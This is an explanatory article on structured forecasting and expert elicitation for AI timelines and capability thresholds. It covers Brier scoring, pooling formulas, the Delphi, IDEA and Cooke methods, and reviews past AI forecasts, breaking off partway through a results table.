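# Structured forecasting and consensus-building on AI timelines and capability thresholds

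## Forecasts, panels and what counts as agreement

Informed people place the arrival of advanced AI anywhere from a few years to several decades away. They also disagree about today's AI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its models had not crossed a warning line in its safety policy. Anthropic had invited evaluators at the nonprofit METR to check this claim, and their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models had crossed the line.

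Researchers have several methods for handling such disputes. Some collect estimates from a panel and combine them into a single number. Others bring opponents together to design a test, investigate a question jointly, or identify exactly what they disagree about. These methods use some terms from forecasting and a few specific to AI. An *AI timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which AI first reaches a stated level of capability. The level people most often have in mind is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ enough that an estimate means little without its definition. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of AI capability that, once reached, should trigger a safeguard or some other response. One example is Anthropic's warning line, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles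 the pace of progress.

### Probabilities instead of dates

A *probabilistic forecast* assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 0.7 (or 70%) chance of rain tomorrow or a 0.2 chance of AGI by 2035. The number represents how strongly the forecaster expects the event, and it allows a comparison that ordinary words do not.

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows the problem with expressing probabilities in words. METR's reviewers thought it "plausible" that the models of 15 July 2026 had crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nonetheless leaned towards thinking that they had not. Both statements are consistent with a probability of 35%, and perhaps with one of 15%. An outsider deciding how much security the situation calls for would want to know which of the two it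 is.

For a timeline, one probability is not enough, because the question is about when as well as whether. A forecaster has to say how likely AGI is by 2030, by 2040, by 2060 and so on, and the answers together trace a curve that rises with time. It need not rise to 100%, since AGI might never come. People usually shorten the curve to its *median*, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. That loses a great deal. Take two invented forecasters:

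| Probability of AGI by the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 15% | 1% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 70% | 95% |
| 2100 | 80% | 99% |

A and B both answer 2040 when asked when AGI will arrive. But A's probability of arrival by 2030 is fifteen times B's, and A also gives a one-in-five chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of the century. A and B are therefore giving the government quite different advice about whether to prepare for AGI arriving before 2030.

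The same thing happens in public argument. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, which build better ones again) less than a year away. He then lists ways it might not happen: the companies could stop, the estimates could be wrong, or some bottleneck could appear. A reader who remembers only "2027" loses those qualifications. Someone who expressed the same view as a probability distribution would have to decide how likely each of these possibilities is.

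### Resolution criteria

*Resolution criteria* are the rules, fixed in advance, for judging a forecasting question true or false. They specify what counts as the event, the deadline, whose evidence will be used, and how to handle awkward cases. Without them, two people who interpret the question differently can give different probabilities without disagreeing, or give the same probability but mean different things by it.

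A forecasting question about rain is fairly easy to settle. Someone chooses a place, a period and a minimum amount, and a gauge measures the rainfall. No such instrument exists for AGI, so people who write questions about AI often use a measure that some organisation already publishes. METR proposed a popular one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a human expert would need. METR estimates it by timing people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, running the AI on the same tasks and fitting a curve of success against human time. The figure therefore describes how hard a task the system can manage, not how long the system works.

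Suppose a panel considers the question "Before 1 January 2029, will METR publish a 50% time horizon of at least 100 hours for a public model?" METR posts its measurements on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also says there that its list should not be treated as a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the capacity to test everything. The question could therefore resolve "no" because METR had too few long tasks or too few staff, even if AI had improved enormously. A forecaster who expects very fast progress might sensibly answer 20%, and a reader would be wrong to take that as scepticism about AI.

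A "yes" would also leave plenty to dispute. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's measure greatly overstate how long a task AI can complete in real research. METR points out that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and has no automatic scoring. Question writers can pick an event that anybody can check, but it may stop reflecting what people care about. Or they can ask about that directly ("Can AI do most of the work of a research scientist?"), but then they have to find a judge whom everyone will accept.

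Loose criteria cause trouble with thresholds as well. Anthropic's policy, as Zinner describes it, allows the company to meet the threshold on a doubling that it observes *or expects*. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, in the technical document accompanying its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But a forecasting question written a year earlier that asked only whether Anthropic would have "crossed its threshold" by that week would have been very hard to resolve.

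### Calibration and the Brier score

Once questions resolve, the obvious test of a forecaster is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. She is well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which she gave a 70% chance happened, about 20% of those to which she gave 20%, and so on. If only half of her 70% events happened, she is overconfident at that level. A single forecast cannot show whether she is well calibrated, because even when 70% is the right probability, the event fails to happen three times in ten.

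The usual way of turning forecasts and outcomes into a score comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and the problem that bothered him was that forecasters learned to play the scoring system, forecasting whatever would earn a good mark and not what they believed. The *Brier score* in its common modern form is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 70%:

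- if the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09;
- if it does not happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

For many forecasts one takes the average. Somebody who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25, which makes a handy reference point. (Brier's own version adds up the squared differences for every possible outcome, rain and no rain alike, so it runs from 0 to 2 and a successful 70% forecast scores 0.18 there. Readers comparing older and newer figures need to check which version they have.)

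What about playing the system? Suppose that a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but announces *q*. By her own lights she will get (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and *q*² with probability 1 − *p*. Multiply out and collect the terms, and her expected score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

She cannot control the second term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The first term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If she believes 70% and says 70%, she expects 0.21. If she rounds up to 100% to sound decisive, she expects 0.30.

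Calibration alone is a rather weak achievement, as an example in Brier's paper shows. He lists ten real forecasts of rain or no rain, and it rained on three of the ten days. A forecaster who had said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but useless to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a given day. In the modern form of the score, that constant forecast scores 0.21. The actual forecasts score better, at about 0.095, because they distinguished the wet days from the dry ones. Brier therefore wanted forecasters to give probabilities that matched the frequencies, and to make as many forecasts near 0 and 1 as their knowledge could justify.

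Researchers can use scores like these to identify people who forecast well. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Organisers of AI panels often recruit superforecasters alongside specialists, on the theory that a person may know a great deal about machine learning and still be poor at estimating probabilities.

I think the method in general carries over to AI timelines less well than one would like, because nobody can score a forecast about 2050 before 2050, and the first arrival of AGI, if it comes, will be a one-time event. Forecasters therefore have no long run of similar cases from which to estimate a frequency.

 

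Organisers can score the early dates in a timeline by treating each row of the table above as a yes-or-no question, but the forecasters' scores may differ very little. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, A's 15% scores 0.0225 and B's 1% scores 0.0001. B's score is better by about 0.02, far less than the gap between a good and a bad guess on one ordinary question. For the distant dates, people who trust a forecaster's record are assuming that skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

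### Aggregate, consensus and shared decision

When many people forecast the same thing, three quite different things can come out, and people often call all of them "agreement".

An *aggregate* is one number computed from many forecasts, such as their median or mean. It exists whether or not the forecasters agree. A *consensus* is a statement that the participants accept. A *shared decision* is a course of action that all the participants support, even if their estimates differ.

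In an invented panel, eight experts each give the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not. Their answers are 2029, 2030, 2030, 2032, 2060, 2062, 2065 and 2070. The median is 2046, halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, and the mean is about 2047. A newspaper could truthfully report 2046 as the panel's median forecast, but every member's answer is at least 14 years from that date. Four members expect AGI well before 2046 and four well after, so there might be nobody on the panel who would sign a statement that "AGI will probably arrive in the mid-2040s". Changing one member can also move the median a long way. If someone who answers 2060 replaced the member who answered 2032, the median would rise to 2060, even though the other seven forecasts stayed the same.

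The panel might still reach a consensus on some other statement. For example, all eight might accept that arrival by the end of 2032 has at least a 5% chance, or that a particular test would be informative.

They might also reach a shared decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would avert a loss of $50 million if AGI arrives by the end of 2032, and everybody cares only about the expected cost. The safeguard is then worth buying for anyone who puts the probability of AGI by that date above 1/50, or 2%. The four early forecasters all put it at 50% or more, since their medians fall no later than 2032. Suppose the four late ones put it at 5%. All eight vote to buy, although their forecasts of the date are no closer than before. If the safeguard costs $10 million instead, the threshold rises to 20%, and the panel again splits four to four.

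Whether two organisations agree can depend on which claim is meant, as with METR and Anthropic. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. A reviewer can make that criticism and still believe the claim. In its August review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, then wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

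As for the eight experts, there are several possible reasons why they are so far apart, and more than one may apply:

- They may use different definitions, so that one is dating AI that can do any desk job and another is dating AI that can also run a factory.
- They may disagree about present facts, such as how much AI is speeding up research inside the companies.
- They may accept the same facts and make different forecasts of other things that matter, such as how much computing power companies will buy.
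- They may hold different causal beliefs, for instance about whether better performance on tidy software tasks leads to better performance on messy real work.
- They may start from different *priors*, the probabilities they assigned before considering a given piece of evidence, and so end up in different places after seeing the same evidence.
- They may have different values, which ought not to affect the date at all but can divide two people who both say 20% over how much a precaution is worth.

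## How separate expert judgments are combined into one estimate

The eight experts in the last example disagree about when AGI will arrive, but a government that consults them may still want one figure. Whoever produces it has to decide whether the experts learn what the others think and may then change their answers, and which formula to use to combine the final answers. For unlikely disasters, the choice of formula can change the result a hundredfold.

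### Pooling formulas

Suppose that *n* forecasters give the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ for the same event. Four rules are in common use:

- The *mean* is (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*.
- The *median* is the middle forecast, or the point halfway between the middle two if *n* is even.
- For the *geometric mean of odds*, convert each probability into odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 20% becomes 0.25. Multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root: *O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*). The pooled probability is *O*/(1 + *O*).
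- *Extremizing* means raising the pooled odds to a power *d* greater than 1 before converting them back, which gives *O*ᵈ/(1 + *O*ᵈ). The result moves away from 50%, towards whichever of 0% and 100% is nearer.

If three forecasters give a disaster a 2%, 10% and 40% chance, the mean is 17.3% and the median is 10%. The corresponding odds are 0.0204, 0.1111 and 0.6667. Their product is 0.00151, and the cube root of that, the geometric mean of the odds, is 0.1148, which converts to a probability of about 10.3%. Extremizing with *d* = 1.5 raises 0.1148 to the power 1.5, which gives odds of 0.0389, or a probability of about 3.7%.

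When three forecasters give probabilities of 2%, 10% and 40%, the mean is 17.3% and the median is 10%. The 40% forecast contributes 13.3 of the mean's 17.3 percentage points. If that forecast rose to 95%, the mean would more than double, but the median would stay at 10%. The geometric mean of the original forecasts' odds corresponds to a probability close to 10%, because the odds increase by about the same factor from 2% to 10% as from 10% to 40%.

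The extremized figure is lower than two of the three forecasts. The argument for it is that each forecaster gives a less extreme probability because she lacks information that the others have. For example, three doctors might each see a different test result for a patient who was as likely to be ill as healthy before testing. If each result on its own makes the patient 90% likely to be healthy, all three doctors say 90%, and any average of their answers is 90% too. But if the tests err independently, someone who saw all the results could multiply the three odds of 9 to 1 together and get 729 to 1, or 99.9%, which is equivalent to extremizing with *d* = 3. If the doctors had all read the same test, the right answer would be 90%, and *d* should be 1.

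The choice of exponent therefore depends on how much one believes the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Researchers who fitted it to past forecasts got values from about 1.2 to 3.9. In the example, the low end of that range gives roughly 7.5% and the high end roughly 0.02%.

The formula also assumes 50% as the neutral starting point, which made sense for the patient but makes little sense for a rare disaster. One can instead push the pooled odds *O* away from the odds *B* of the historical base rate, using *B* × (*O*/*B*)ᵈ. Suppose disasters of this kind have happened in 1% of past cases. All three forecasts are above 1%, so each forecaster presumably has some reason to think this case worse than usual. With *d* = 1.5, the pooled estimate rises to about 28%, compared with 3.7% when the same forecasts are pushed away from 50%.

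How much any of this matters depends on where the forecasts lie:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Extremized, *d* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32%, 40%, 70% | 47.3% | 40% | 47.4% | 46.1% |
| 2%, 10%, 40% | 17.3% | 10% | 10.3% | 3.7% |
| 0.01%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.48% | 0.03% |

The top row adds thirty percentage points to each of the original forecasts, and the choice of rule there would change few decisions. In the bottom row, the mean is more than a hundred times the extremized figure. If the event would cost $100 billion, somebody who cares only about expected cost should pay up to $3.7 billion to remove the risk according to the mean, but about $33 million according to the extremized figure.

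No rule for combining forecasts is neutral. If one of three forecasters says 10%, the mean will be above 3% whatever the other two say, and whether she has relevant knowledge or is bad at estimating probabilities. With the geometric mean of odds, a single forecast of 0% makes the panel's estimate 0%. For grave risks, an organiser should at least choose the rule before seeing the forecasts and publish the individual forecasts with the result.

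### Delphi

The best-known procedure for questioning a panel comes from the RAND Corporation. In the 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer wanted to know how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The task, as quoted by Skulmoski et al. (2007), included choosing the best targets from a Soviet planner's point of view. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and after further questionnaires the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

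In a Delphi exercise, a facilitator sends every expert the same questions and the experts answer privately. The facilitator works out the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and sends these to everyone without revealing who gave which answer. Then the experts answer again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone outside the middle half has to defend or reconsider their answer and the others can see the arguments. The rounds go on until the answers settle. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) suggests that three rounds of numerical questions are generally enough, with 5 to 20 experts. The final figure is the median or mean of the last answers, with every expert counted equally.

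In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) said they aimed to obtain the most reliable "opinion consensus" of a group. The method produces an aggregate rather than a consensus, since nobody has to accept the final number.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested whether extra rounds make a group's estimate more accurate. His subjects were paid students, most of them from the University of California, Los Angeles. He asked them about facts found in an almanac, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students did not know the answers but could make reasonable guesses, which Dalkey could check. Between rounds he showed them the median and quartiles of the group's answers. The median became more accurate on 89 of the 220 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so 64% of the changes were improvements.

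Dalkey also compared questionnaires with discussion by having ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answer twenty questions. Each group answered half the questions by discussion and half by questionnaire. The median questionnaire answer was closer to the truth on 13 questions, and the answer agreed in discussion was closer on 7. Dalkey acknowledged that this result could easily be due to chance.

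Dalkey also offered an explanation for why the medians improved. The students who kept their first answers had tended to be more accurate to begin with. Those who changed their answers mostly moved towards the middle, which brought the group as a whole closer to the students who hadn't changed. But the distance between a student's answer and the median had far more influence on whether he changed it than the distance between his answer and the truth, an effect Dalkey called the "pull of the median". The spread of answers shrank more than the error did, and he concluded that the students had converged too much. Anyone who judged the second-round answers by how closely they agreed would therefore have overestimated their accuracy.

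Later studies mostly favour Delphi. Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. They found that Delphi groups did better than "statistical groups", whose members answer one or more times without interacting, in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two, though the reviewers' later chapter counts only one study in that last group. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured ways of running a group.

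A count of wins does not show how large the improvements were. Some experimenters also included a control group whose members answered the questions again without feedback. According to Rowe and Wright, feedback was unnecessary or even harmful in these comparisons, so some of the improvement credited to Delphi may come from thinking about a question twice.

Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. One experiment they describe used two panels, one of computing staff and one of naval personnel. Over the rounds, each panel became more accurate on questions from its own field and less accurate on other questions. This is a reason to be cautious about generalising from studies in which students answer almanac questions, although here the result favours using experts.

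### Sackman's objection

Sackman (1974), Delphi's harshest critic, also worked at RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, he examined about 150 studies and concluded that organisations should stop using the method until it had been scientifically established. He argued that the agreement at the end of a Delphi exercise was "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". People move towards a group's opinion when they learn it, and Delphi participants learn it after every round.

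One of his illustrations is a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist McGregor asked 246 people to predict the following year's membership of the American Communist Party. Without any figures, the middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. McGregor then gave the same people membership figures for earlier years that were five times too high, and the middle half of their answers narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000. A separate group who saw the correct figures mostly predicted between 33,000 and 38,000. The false figures had therefore produced close agreement on a number that was far too large.

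McGregor gave people false facts, though, while a Delphi facilitator gives them a summary of one another's opinions. The example proves that feedback can create agreement without accuracy, but not that Delphi feedback usually does.

Sackman also thought that panelists answered too quickly. As a panelist himself, he got through 207 items on one questionnaire in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each, and told the director that he had no confidence in the answers. Many items were also very vague. Experts asked when some technology would be in "widespread use" could interpret the phrase in different ways, so the panel might converge on a date without agreeing on what would happen then. He also recalled a Delphi exercise on the 1952 presidential election in which the seven panelists converged after four rounds on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Eisenhower.

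Helmer replied by calling the report a "singularly vituperative attack". Dalkey's experiments provide a better reply. If conformity were the only effect, the median would be as likely to get worse as to improve, but it improved 89 times and got worse 51 times. In each of his eleven groups, it improved at least as often as it got worse.

Rowe and Wright partly accept this criticism. They write that statistical feedback may encourage the group pressure that Delphi was meant to prevent, and they blame the simplified form that most experimenters use, in which panelists see averages but no arguments. In their own experiment, people who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received averages, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. Dalkey had also tried circulating reasons and found that it did not help, but his subjects were students guessing at almanac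 facts, who may have had few good reasons to share.

The two sides even read the same evidence differently. A doctoral student named Campbell had graduate students forecast 16 economic indices, some using Delphi and some using whatever methods they liked. Dalkey reports that Delphi was more accurate on 13 and less accurate on 2. Sackman objects that the Delphi forecasts were not substantially different from a simple extrapolation of the recent figures. Both may be right, since Delphi can produce better forecasts than people would otherwise make and still be no better than simple extrapolation.

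Sackman seems right that a narrow range in the last round is poor evidence that the experts know the answer, or even that they agree, but his recommendation to abandon the method looks too strong given the comparisons that Rowe and Wright later collected. He also complained about how people reported their results, and one easy precaution is to publish the first-round answers as well as the last, so that readers can see how much the experts already agreed before the feedback.

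### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") is a modified Delphi method that restores discussion among the experts. It is used mainly in conservation and natural resource management. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* criticizes these fields for still consulting experts mostly informally.

Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes a process that begins with recruiting a varied group of experts. Each expert looks into the question independently and gives a private first estimate. The facilitator combines the estimates and shows each expert how their own compares with the rest. The facilitator then leads a discussion in which the experts can ask what a question means or present evidence that others have missed. They do not have to agree. Afterwards each expert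 gives a second anonymous estimate, and the facilitator combines these into the final figure.

Under the protocol, each expert estimates a quantity, such as the number of fish in a bay, by giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Experts choose different confidence levels, so the facilitator rescales their ranges to the same level before averaging them. Suppose an expert gives limits of 10 and 40 and a best guess of 20, and is 50% sure of the range. To get an 80% range, the facilitator multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/50. The lower limit becomes 20 − 10 × 1.6 = 4 and the upper limit becomes 20 + 20 × 1.6 = 52. This rule of thumb assumes that the width of the range grows in proportion to the confidence level.

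The final figure is usually an equally weighted average of the experts' second estimates. A facilitator who has data on the experts' past accuracy can use unequal weights instead.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a test in which 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef made estimates about 14 future events there. The organisers assigned them at random to eight groups and worked with them remotely. When scored against the outcomes, the groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than the individuals' own, and second-round estimates were more accurate than first-round ones. Because every group used the same protocol, the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from discussion and how much from making a second estimate. Many of the Delphi experiments have the same limitation.

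### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and the usual form of IDEA give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's *classical model* gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Along with the client's questions, each expert answers about ten test questions, called *seed questions*, from the same field, according to *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015). The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. The experts need not see each other's answers, and the method has no round of revision.

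An expert answers each question by giving her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst counts how many true answers fall into each interval. If the expert is well calibrated, about nine in ten of them should lie between her 5th and 95th percentiles.

Cooke turns this into a calibration score by treating the expert as a statistical hypothesis. Write *p*ᵢ for the probabilities she gave the four intervals and *s*ᵢ for the shares of true answers that landed in them. The mismatch is

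*I* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

and with *N* seed questions the analyst compares 2*NI* with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, through bad luck, show a mismatch at least this large.

Suppose two invented experts, Anna and Bruno, each answer ten seed questions. Five of the true answers fall in each of Anna's two middle intervals, and none fall outside them. Her 2*NI* is 2.1 and her score is about 0.55. Bruno's ranges are too narrow, so three true answers fall below his 5th percentile, three above his 95th, and two in each middle interval. His 2*NI* is 15 and his score is about 0.002.

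The other component is *informativeness*, which rewards experts for giving narrow ranges. If *r*ᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that interval *i* covers, the score for one question is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ), and the analyst averages this over the questions. An expert who spreads probability almost evenly over the whole range scores close to zero.

An expert's weight is her calibration score times her informativeness, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Bruno's narrow ranges might make him twice as informative as Anna, but she would still get more than 99% of the weight. Experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight. The analyst usually sets that minimum at the level that makes the combined panel perform best on the seed questions. The final answer is the weighted mean of the experts' probability distributions.

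Averaging experts' probabilities can give a different forecast from averaging their dates. If one expert is confident that AGI will arrive around 2030 and another that it will arrive around 2060, averaging their percentiles produces a confident forecast of about 2045, which both think unlikely. Averaging their probabilities produces a distribution with peaks near 2030 and 2060. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that the median of a performance-weighted combination of distributions had 43% less prediction error than a plain average of the experts' medians. The median of an equally weighted combination had 29% less, so on these data an organiser could get much of the benefit without testing the experts.

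Since the analyst picks the weights to suit the seed questions, success on those questions proves little. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professionally commissioned studies from 2006 to March 2015. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study. They then split the seed questions, set the weights on one part and scored the results on the other. Performance weighting did worse, as expected, but still beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be about 0.001.

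That is decent evidence that some experts are better than others at this, and that ten questions can help identify them. But Colson and Cooke's measure multiplies calibration by informativeness, so performance weights can score higher by giving narrower ranges even if they are somewhat less well calibrated. The held-out questions were also themselves seed questions, with answers that somebody could look up, so the test does not establish that the weights work equally well for the questions the client hired the experts to answer.

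### The Good Judgment Project

The largest test of pooled forecasts was a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Teams forecast geopolitical events by assigning probabilities to the same set of questions, and the organisers scored them once the outcomes were known. The Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania, won.

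The project had thousands of volunteers forecast online instead of meeting as a panel. Some worked alone, some could read and criticise their teammates' forecasts and reasons, and others traded in prediction markets, where the price of a contract serves as the group's probability. Outside the markets, forecasters could revise their probabilities as news came in, until the question closed, so the project could produce a new aggregate every day. It averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records, and then extremized the result.

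Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the project beat the simple average of the crowd, and give four reasons: training against common errors of judgment, incentives for careful thinking in teams and markets, special teams of superforecasters, and tuning of the formulas used to combine forecasts. The organisers could assign people to different conditions, so they could also compare training with no training, and teams with individuals, on the same questions. Few Delphi studies approach this scale.

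Another often-quoted result is the project's roughly 30% advantage over a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded. The project's figure came from a tuned formula and the market's from trading, so some of the gap probably reflects the aggregation method. The two groups also had different incentives. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the analysts' access to secrets or the volunteers' talent.

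The tuning depended on hundreds of resolved questions, whose outcomes showed which forecasters deserved more weight and which exponent would have worked best. The project could then test these choices on new questions.

### What long-range AI questions lack

The events in IARPA's tournament mostly resolved within a year. Dalkey's almanac questions had answers already, and so did many of Cooke's seed questions. An organiser could therefore quickly check whether an estimate was accurate, but may have to wait until 2050 to check a forecast about AGI in that year.

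Feedback also helps forecasters improve. Someone who answers a hundred questions in a year and sees her Brier scores can discover that events she gave a 90% chance happened only 70% of the time, and adjust. Someone who has predicted since 2015 that AGI will arrive in 2040 has learned much about AI since then, but she still has no score for that forecast.

AI has plenty of short-range questions that could serve as seed questions, such as benchmark results at the end of next year or company spending on computing. An organiser could use them to weight a panel as Cooke does, and the weights would probably be better than nothing. But this assumes that skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. There is reason to doubt that here, because experts with a feel for recent trends would do well on the seed questions, and the disagreement over AGI is partly about whether those trends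 will continue.

Extremizing has an even weaker basis. In geopolitics, researchers could fit the exponent to past outcomes, and for many questions they could look up how often similar events had happened. There is no comparable set of past cases for AGI. AI experts also read many of the same papers and use the same systems, which suggests an exponent close to 1, but some of them know things about unreleased models that the others don't, which suggests a higher one. If an organiser extremizes a panel's 10% to 4%, the change mostly reflects the organiser's own opinion.

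Rowe and Wright cite evidence that expertise adds little to forecasts of change but is more useful for assessing present conditions. If that holds for AI, specialists should have more to contribute to a dispute over whether an existing model has crossed a capability threshold than to forecasts of future AI, as long as the model's developer lets them see the evidence.

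## How accurate panels have been about AI

Experts have been forecasting AI progress for more than sixty years, so some of their forecasts can now be checked. Some of the oldest come from a study that Olaf Helmer, one of the inventors of Delphi, ran at RAND in 1963 and 1964. The most thorough test so far is a tournament held in 2022, whose first results came out in 2025. The RAND experts mostly expected AI to advance sooner than it did, while the tournament's participants underestimated its progress.

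### RAND's forecasts from 1964

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 completed at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. Six panels covered subjects such as automation, space and the prevention of war. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, typically with 14 or 15 responses per round. For most events, the experts estimated the year by which the event had a 50% chance of happening, and the report gives the median and quartiles of those years.

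Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel a vague question about when machines would be intelligent, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the last round, they explained that "comprehend" only meant being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984 through 2000.

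No machine could do this in 1990 or 2000. The first systems that could plausibly qualify were the large language models of the 2020s, so the median was about thirty years too early. Gordon and Helmer also asked three of the panels for the year by which they were 90% confident each event would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far in the future as the 50% year. By that ratio, an expert who answered 1990 would have been 90% confident that the machine would exist by about 2011.

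The panel also expected other kinds of automation too early. It predicted widespread automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning by 1979. Gordon and Helmer list the panel's events in order of median date, which puts both grammatically correct automatic translation and office automation that displaces a quarter of the workforce between 1974 and 1979. Machine translation became good enough for everyday use only in the 2010s, and office machines had displaced far less than a quarter of the workforce by 1979.

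*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short retrospective published by RAND, judges the study more favorably. It counts automatic translators, artificial organs and the loss of some jobs to robots among the predictions that came true. That is fair if the question is whether these things would ever happen, but the panel also gave dates, and a government that relied on them would have prepared for mass unemployment decades too soon. The panel underestimated population growth, though. The experts expected the world's population to reach 8 billion by 2100, and Bauman points out that it was already 7.8 billion in 2020.

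Some AI pioneers made similar mistakes individually. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes Herbert Simon, who predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1½, which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989.

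### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast outcomes ranging from AI test scores in the next few years to the chance of human extinction by 2100.

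*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate, and everyone submitted individual forecasts again. People typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI designed the incentives to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed about the risk of extinction, but FRI had a large set of carefully considered forecasts that it could check.

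By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve on four tests:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
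| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
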